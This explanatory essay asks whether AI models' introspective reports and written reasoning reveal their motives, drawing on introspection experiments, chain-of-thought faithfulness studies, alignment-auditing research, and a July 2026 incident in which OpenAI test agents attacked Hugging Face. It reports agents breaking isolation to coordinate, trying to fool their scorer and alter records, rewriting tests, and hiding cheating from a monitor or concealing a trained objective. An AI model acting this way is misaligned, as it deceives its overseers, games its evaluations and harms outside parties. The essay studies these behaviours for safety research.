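The model clearly detected most of the injections. But when it reported that something had happened, it correctly identified the kind of interference in only 52% of the injection trials and 62% of the prompt trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the other wording, its accuracy was close to chance.

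Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, because people outside Anthropic can't alter those models' activations. Singh and colleagues also used heavy-handed prompts, such as telling a model that it is obsessed with sushi. A model that then says "you injected a thought about sushi" is wrong about the method but right that something has pushed it towards sushi. Ana would make the same kind of mistake if her therapist's suggestion gave her a new wish and she took it for an old one.

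Even a model that passed this test might not be monitoring itself. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a certain measure of the activations is too high. The rule could be very reliable without representing anything as a state of its own. This matters for whether models introspect in a strong sense, but less for whether we should believe their reports, because a report can be good evidence without self-monitoring, just as a smoke alarm is good evidence of smoke.

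The content of the report is a more serious problem for motives. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argued in 2026 that models detect that something is unusual but can't reliably identify the concept that caused it, and often guess a common word. A report that can't distinguish fear from ambition would be of little use to the person listening to Ana. However, under Lindsey's strict scoring, some models do sometimes name the right concept.

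The effect persists when researchers remove the injected pattern before asking for the report, according to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026). Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned a Qwen model to detect injections, and it found 95.5% of them with no false alarms. But fine-tuning can teach a model the narrow skill of detecting injections, so this result doesn't show that ordinary models have a general ability to detect their internal states.

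### Which parts of the model produce the report?

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines how such reports arise inside three smaller models. A model reads ten labelled words. The researchers either inject a concept at one of the words or do nothing, and the model must give the label of the altered word or answer "none". They score only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on its own earlier output.

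| Model | Names the right word after an injection | Says "none" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten words would be right 10% of the time. The figures are averages over six ways of labelling the words, and results varied greatly with the labels. When the labels were digits in random order, LLaMA answered "none" in only 13% of the trials without an injection. The researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best, so the table doesn't show how models do with concepts in general.

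They traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one place in the text to another. The gate heads, in the middle layers, affect whether the model reports a change at all. The researchers selected 32 of them in each model, about 3% or 4% of its heads. The router heads, one or two in a later layer, help determine which word the model names.

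The researchers showed this by copying the heads' outputs from one run of a model to another. When they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with an injection, the model reported more changes even though nothing had changed. In another test, they copied the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs from an injection at a different word. The models named the router heads' word in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' word in 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their normal outputs, the models answered "none" more often, even though the router heads still carried the location.

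So a model can have information about an internal change that it doesn't report. The gate heads' sensitivity to the change mattered more than its size. Concepts that models located well changed the main signal the gate heads read by only 8% to 22% more than concepts they located poorly, but the heads picked up that signal 20% to 80% more strongly. A large change can therefore go unreported if the gate heads are not sensitive to it.

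This experiment meets the objection that the model could find the answer in the text, but not the objection about unusual states, because it had no trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an unusual internal state can itself be introspection if the report satisfies Lindsey's criteria. The two sides partly disagree about what "introspection" should mean. Even if they agreed that these reports depend on activations, they might not know which activations a model can report on.

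### Asking about a mood

An injection is sudden and artificial, but something like a mood can develop during a conversation without intervention. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied eight models in 100 conversations each. They found the activation patterns that distinguish happy from sad replies, and did the same for interest, focus and impulsivity. After each of the model's ten replies in a conversation, they measured these patterns and asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for instance on how happy it was. They kept the questions and ratings out of the rest of the conversation.

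The ratings responded to internal states. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards happiness or another of the states, its rating of that state moved in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and state. But the ratings were a poor measure of the state the model had been in before the question. Over the conversations, the measured levels of happiness, interest and focus fell on average, while the models' ratings of them rose. Where ratings and states were clearly related, states measured before the question explained only 2% of the variation in the ratings, and states measured after it explained 13.6%.

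The question about happiness shifted the measured state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the start of the reply to an ordinary message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted it just as much, so the mention of happiness was not the cause. The model may have been preparing to write a number instead of a paragraph. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge that their later measurement may partly pick up the rating the model is about to give. If so, even the 13.6% overstates how well the ratings reflect a mood.

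The ratings were not very specific either. A rating was most closely related to the state it was supposed to describe in only 9 of the 32 combinations. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, ratings of happiness had an association of 0.77 with interest and only 0.10 with happiness, so using them to measure that model's happiness would mostly have measured its interest. Larger models' ratings were no more specific, though the largest model had only 27 billion parameters and the researchers tried only one wording for each state.

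### From injected concepts to motives

None of these studies tests whether a model can report a motive, and Lindsey leaves preferences for future work. We can't assume his 20% figure applies to motives, because a motive differs from an injected concept or a mood in ways that could make it easier or harder to report.

A motive may be easier to ask about than a passing state because it lasts. Martorell and Bianchi's questions changed the models' activations, but a question can't change a preference that training has stored in a model. At most, it can affect whether the preference is active while the model answers. Similarly, Ana's dread may fade while she thinks about a question, but she won't stop wanting to leave.

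A lasting motive can also be harder to notice. If models report injections because they notice something unusual, they may miss a motive that is always there. A model that has preferred quiet hotels since its training has no recent change to detect. It could still report the preference from a stored description of itself, as Plunkett and colleagues' models may have done. Likewise, a woman who has always feared her father may not notice the fear, though she would notice a new one.

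*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a state that influences a model without appearing in its reports. The researchers injected patterns for pain into the model, which changed its behaviour. The patterns were still detectable in its activations at the point where it formed its answer, and the researchers could train it to name them without error. Yet only one of their ways of asking produced more reports of pain than the control conditions did, and the difference was only 2.2 percentage points. If motives can behave in the same way, a model's denial that it has a hidden motive is weak evidence that it has none.

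To test reports of motives directly, researchers could combine these methods with planted preferences. They could train a model to prefer quiet hotels, then weaken the activations that carry the preference and see whether the model reports a weaker preference as well as choosing quiet hotels less often. They would also need a comparison model that lacks the preference but has a prompt saying that it loves quiet. If that model claimed to have wanted quiet hotels since its training, its reports would be no better than Ana's at distinguishing an old wish from a recent suggestion.

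An independent observer should also guess the model's preference after reading everything the model reads and writes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes that studies of injected states have not included such an observer. If the model's reports followed the trained preference, ignored the suggested one and were more accurate than the observer's guesses, they would be good evidence that the model can report at least that motive through introspection.

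## Can an AI system's stated reasons show why it acted?

In those experiments, researchers planted the preference or concept, so they knew what a correct report would be. Nobody has that knowledge about a working AI system. Many of these systems are now agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. When an agent does something nobody asked for, its own words are often the first evidence of why.

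Suppose a company tells an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests, and the agent rewrites the tests instead. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so the agent may have first written, "I can't fix this, so I'll change the tests." If a manager asks the next day why it changed them, the agent may say that the tests contained a mistake. If she asks what it wants in general, it may say that it wants to write reliable software.

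Reasoning written before an act can help cause the act, because the model uses what it has already written to produce what comes next. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether it does by cutting models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it, then checking whether the answers changed. If an answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

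An explanation that an agent gives the day after it acts can't have caused the act. The agent may have just reread the record of what it did, in which case another model with the same record could explain the act equally well. Concept injection experiments suggest that a model can also draw on its earlier activations, but a manager reading the explanation can't tell whether the agent did so.

The general statement is the weakest evidence of why the agent rewrote the tests, since the agent may only be repeating what its developers trained it to say. Even if the statement is true, the agent may have acted from some other motive that day.

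### Clues that models use but don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to one of the answers, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to that answer after seeing the clue, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the clue. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. For clues that involved impropriety, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%.

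When the models left out the clue, their reasoning was longer on average than when they mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity. Chen and colleagues also trained a model in settings where following a clue to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the clue less than 2% of the time.

Newer models vary more. Richard Young repeated the experiment on twelve models in *Lie to Me* (2026) and found that they mentioned the clues they had used in about 40% to 90% of cases. A keyword search found signs of the clue in about 88% of the reasoning but only 29% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer can miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. In another 2026 paper, William Walden found that models would deny relying on a clue even when he asked them directly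 about unusual content in the question.

The absence of a clue from a model's stated reasons is stronger evidence that the model didn't use it if the model usually mentions the clues it uses. Suppose a model mentions a clue in 25% of the cases where it uses it, and in 1% of the cases where it doesn't. Someone who was 50% sure that the model had used the clue should become 43% sure after finding no mention of it. If the model mentioned 90% of the clues it used, that person should become about 9% sure. In both cases, a mention would be strong evidence that the model had used the clue.

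A model that doesn't mention the clue isn't necessarily lying. The clue may have changed the answer without affecting the written reasoning, much as the position of the stockings affected shoppers who talked about quality. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that a model can follow a simple clue without written reasoning. When they used clues that took several steps to work out, the models wrote out those steps. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than a simple bias.

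That makes written reasoning more useful for studying agents, whose tasks can take hours. METR (2025), a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, read the reasoning of models that had cheated on its tests and concluded that the models knew the cheating went against users' intentions. But an agent may have to write down its plan for getting past a test, while its motive for passing can influence every step without appearing in the text.

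### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them hacking problems from the ExploitGym collection, in which each agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into in the required way. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents in the test apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages.

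OpenAI at first reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, then examined the incident. They judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to be mainly seeking information about how their work would be scored.

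The agents' situation is part of the evidence for this. Within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. OpenAI in fact ran no such check. An agent with this belief had little use for a stolen answer, but could benefit from learning how to fool the scorer.

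The agents' behaviour before the attack fits this account. Wijk and colleagues estimate that in the day or two before the attack, most of the agents' activity on the shared message board concerned ways to deceive the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to send the others information about how scoring worked, which a wish to find their own solutions would not explain.

The investigators also used the agents' written reasoning. They had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

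| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have given both of the first two reasons (97 + 89 − 100), so these counts can't show which mattered more. The model also picked a main motive for each agent, choosing information about the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues say the two were often hard to separate, because an agent might want records of other attempts to learn about the scorer. They did not have time to check the labels closely.

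The 97 agents' reports were also not independent evidence, because nearly all the agents were copies of the same unreleased model and read the same messages. An agent could have picked up the idea of studying the scorer from the others, just as Ana could have picked up her wish from a therapist.

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that labelled the reasons, also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk calls the model's analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, it described an agent's request to change some Hugging Face code without making clear that the request was deceptive. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but admit they might have missed it. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage, but thinks this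 will probably change in future investigations.

There are also reasons to take the agents' words seriously. The agents wrote them before acting, and the attack was complicated enough to need written plans. Many agents wanted to alter the records of their actions, but they seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning. The agents also wrote openly that the attack went beyond their instructions, which they would have been less likely to do if they were trying to look good to a reader.

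The agents' situation and behaviour support the judgement, but the judgement still relies heavily on the agents' words. The investigators learned even about the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer, which makes stolen answers seem useless, from what the agents wrote. Without those words, an intrusion into private data would look much the same whether the agents wanted solutions or information about the scorer.

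Some of what the agents wrote points to other influences. An agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators hoped to find records of earlier attempts at its own task. Others had no clear idea how the attack would help them. More than 90% of the agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined the attack once it was under way, and one agent reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Seeing so many others join may have influenced agents that gave only the scorer as their reason.

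Some observations would have counted against the investigators' judgement. If the agents had stopped after finding usable solutions, that would have suggested they wanted the solutions. If they had kept attacking long after it was clear that Hugging Face held nothing about the scorer, their main motive would probably have been something else. Activity did fall after the search turned up little about scoring, but many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at about the same time, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. We therefore can't tell how much of the decline was due to loss of interest.

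An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could give the same problems to new copies of the model, in a sealed replica of the original setting, and tell half of them that the scorer checks only the flag. If those copies attacked just as often as the rest, a wish to understand the scorer could not be the main cause. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run this experiment because OpenAI had deactivated the main model and shut out even its own researchers.

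The evidence is good enough for OpenAI to try telling agents exactly how it will score them, which takes little effort. Concluding that agents like these are safe once they know would require much more evidence. Even if the agents did want information about the scorer, they wanted it in order to get a passing score for themselves or for other agents, and the investigation didn't cover how training had made them pursue passing scores so persistently.

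### When training rewards the report

Developers can train a model to say almost anything about itself. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) looked for signs of this in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, had it respond to that prompt, and then asked it to describe and rate what its thinking had been like. Another model judged whether the first had denied having preferences or experiences.

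The models denied having preferences in 11% of their first answers and denied having experiences in 18% of their final ones. The rates varied widely by company. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models made these denials in 82% to 95% of conversations at both stages, while Meta's Llama models hardly ever did. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 rose from 5% at the first stage to 85% at the last.

These differences suggest that the answers reflect company policy at least as much as anything inside the models. But DeTure, an independent researcher who wrote the paper with Claude, only inferred the training from the models' answers. DeTure also argues that the denials are false, because the same models choose prompts when invited to. That is weak evidence, since a model told to pick a prompt can name one without preferring it. The models that didn't deny having experiences are no more believable, because the final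 questionnaire cited research on introspection in language models, which may have encouraged them to describe experiences. DeTure acknowledges that the study measures whether a model's answers are coherent, not whether they are accurate.

The likelihood ratio shows why such training makes a report less useful. Suppose that half of all models tend to flatter users, and that we ask each model whether it does. The percentages here are invented.

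| How developers trained the report | Flatterers that admit it | Others that "admit" it | Probability of flattery after an admission | Probability of flattery after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They didn't | 60% | 20% | 75% | 33% |
| They rewarded denials | 1% | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| They rewarded admissions | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| They rewarded correct answers | 90% | 5% | 95% | 10% |

When developers reward a particular answer whether or not it is true, models with a given tendency and models without it learn to say the same thing, so their reports don't help us tell which models have it. This applies to confessions as well as denials, so a model that readily admits its faults isn't necessarily more honest. When the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, the two groups learn to answer differently, and their reports become better evidence than they were before training.

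Training that discourages admissions may work better on some models than on others. If 2% of the models that flatter still admitted it, compared with 0.2% of those that don't, an admission would be good evidence of flattery, with a likelihood ratio of 10, but a denial would still provide almost no evidence either way.

Rewards can make written reasoning misleading in the same way. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model while a second model monitored its reasoning, and penalised the first model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it. An investigator relying on its innocent-looking reasoning would have been wrong about the motive.

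It can be hard to tell whether training has improved a model's conduct or only the appearance of it. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), researchers taught the model o3 to reason about a rule against scheming before it acted. After this training, o3 withheld or distorted relevant information in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. But the model may have also become better at recognising tests, and the researchers say their results depend on being able to read and trust its reasoning.

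In OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Manas Joglekar and colleagues had a version of GPT-5 write a confession after each answer, listing the instructions it was supposed to follow and saying whether it had followed them. Another model graded the confession only for honesty. The confession could not lower the reward for the original answer, which reduced the incentive to hide faults.

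The researchers then gave the model tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the percentage of misbehaviour it failed to confess was higher. If it had misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those (4.4/20). Joglekar and colleagues found that training improved the honesty of confessions only modestly, and that many confessions seemed to be missing because the model was confused about what it had done.

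Confessions work better for acts than for motives. A grader can see from the code that an agent rewrote its tests, but not whether it did so to finish sooner, to please its manager or to get a high score. If the grader rewards whichever reason sounds most plausible, the model will learn to give plausible reasons, and the reward will again depend on wording. Researchers could avoid this by training models to report planted motives, which they can check. But the skill might not carry over to motives nobody planted, since training in one kind of self-report has so far not always improved another.

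### An objective hidden on purpose

Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well investigators could find a motive that a model wouldn't report. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), they gave a model the aim of getting high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. First they trained it on documents describing 52 invented flaws in these programs. One such flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal its aim when asked about it.

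The model began adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. It also exploited flaws that it had read about but never practised exploiting. We wouldn't expect that from a model that had only learned separate habits, so it is good evidence of a general aim behind its behaviour.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. Only one team lacked full access, so differences between the teams' members may explain part of the result.

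Questioning the model was somewhat useful, but it worked better when it was indirect. When asked directly, the model hid its aim, as it had been trained to do. When researchers had it write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, it sometimes revealed what it knew about reward models, apparently because it had learned to hide this knowledge only when speaking as the assistant.

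Other methods didn't depend on the model disclosing its aim. Some investigators searched the training data and found the documents about the flaws. Others used a program that breaks a model's activations down into recognisable components, and found that components related to the flaws were active while the model answered ordinary requests. They could compare these findings with the model's odd behaviour, so the evidence for the aim came from several sources.

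Finding a motive that nobody planted would probably be harder. Marks and colleagues had described the model's flaws in its training documents, whereas a motive that arises by accident may not appear in any document. The researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack faced other difficulties too. They could read the agents' reasoning but couldn't question the main model, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI didn't include how its behaviour had arisen in training.
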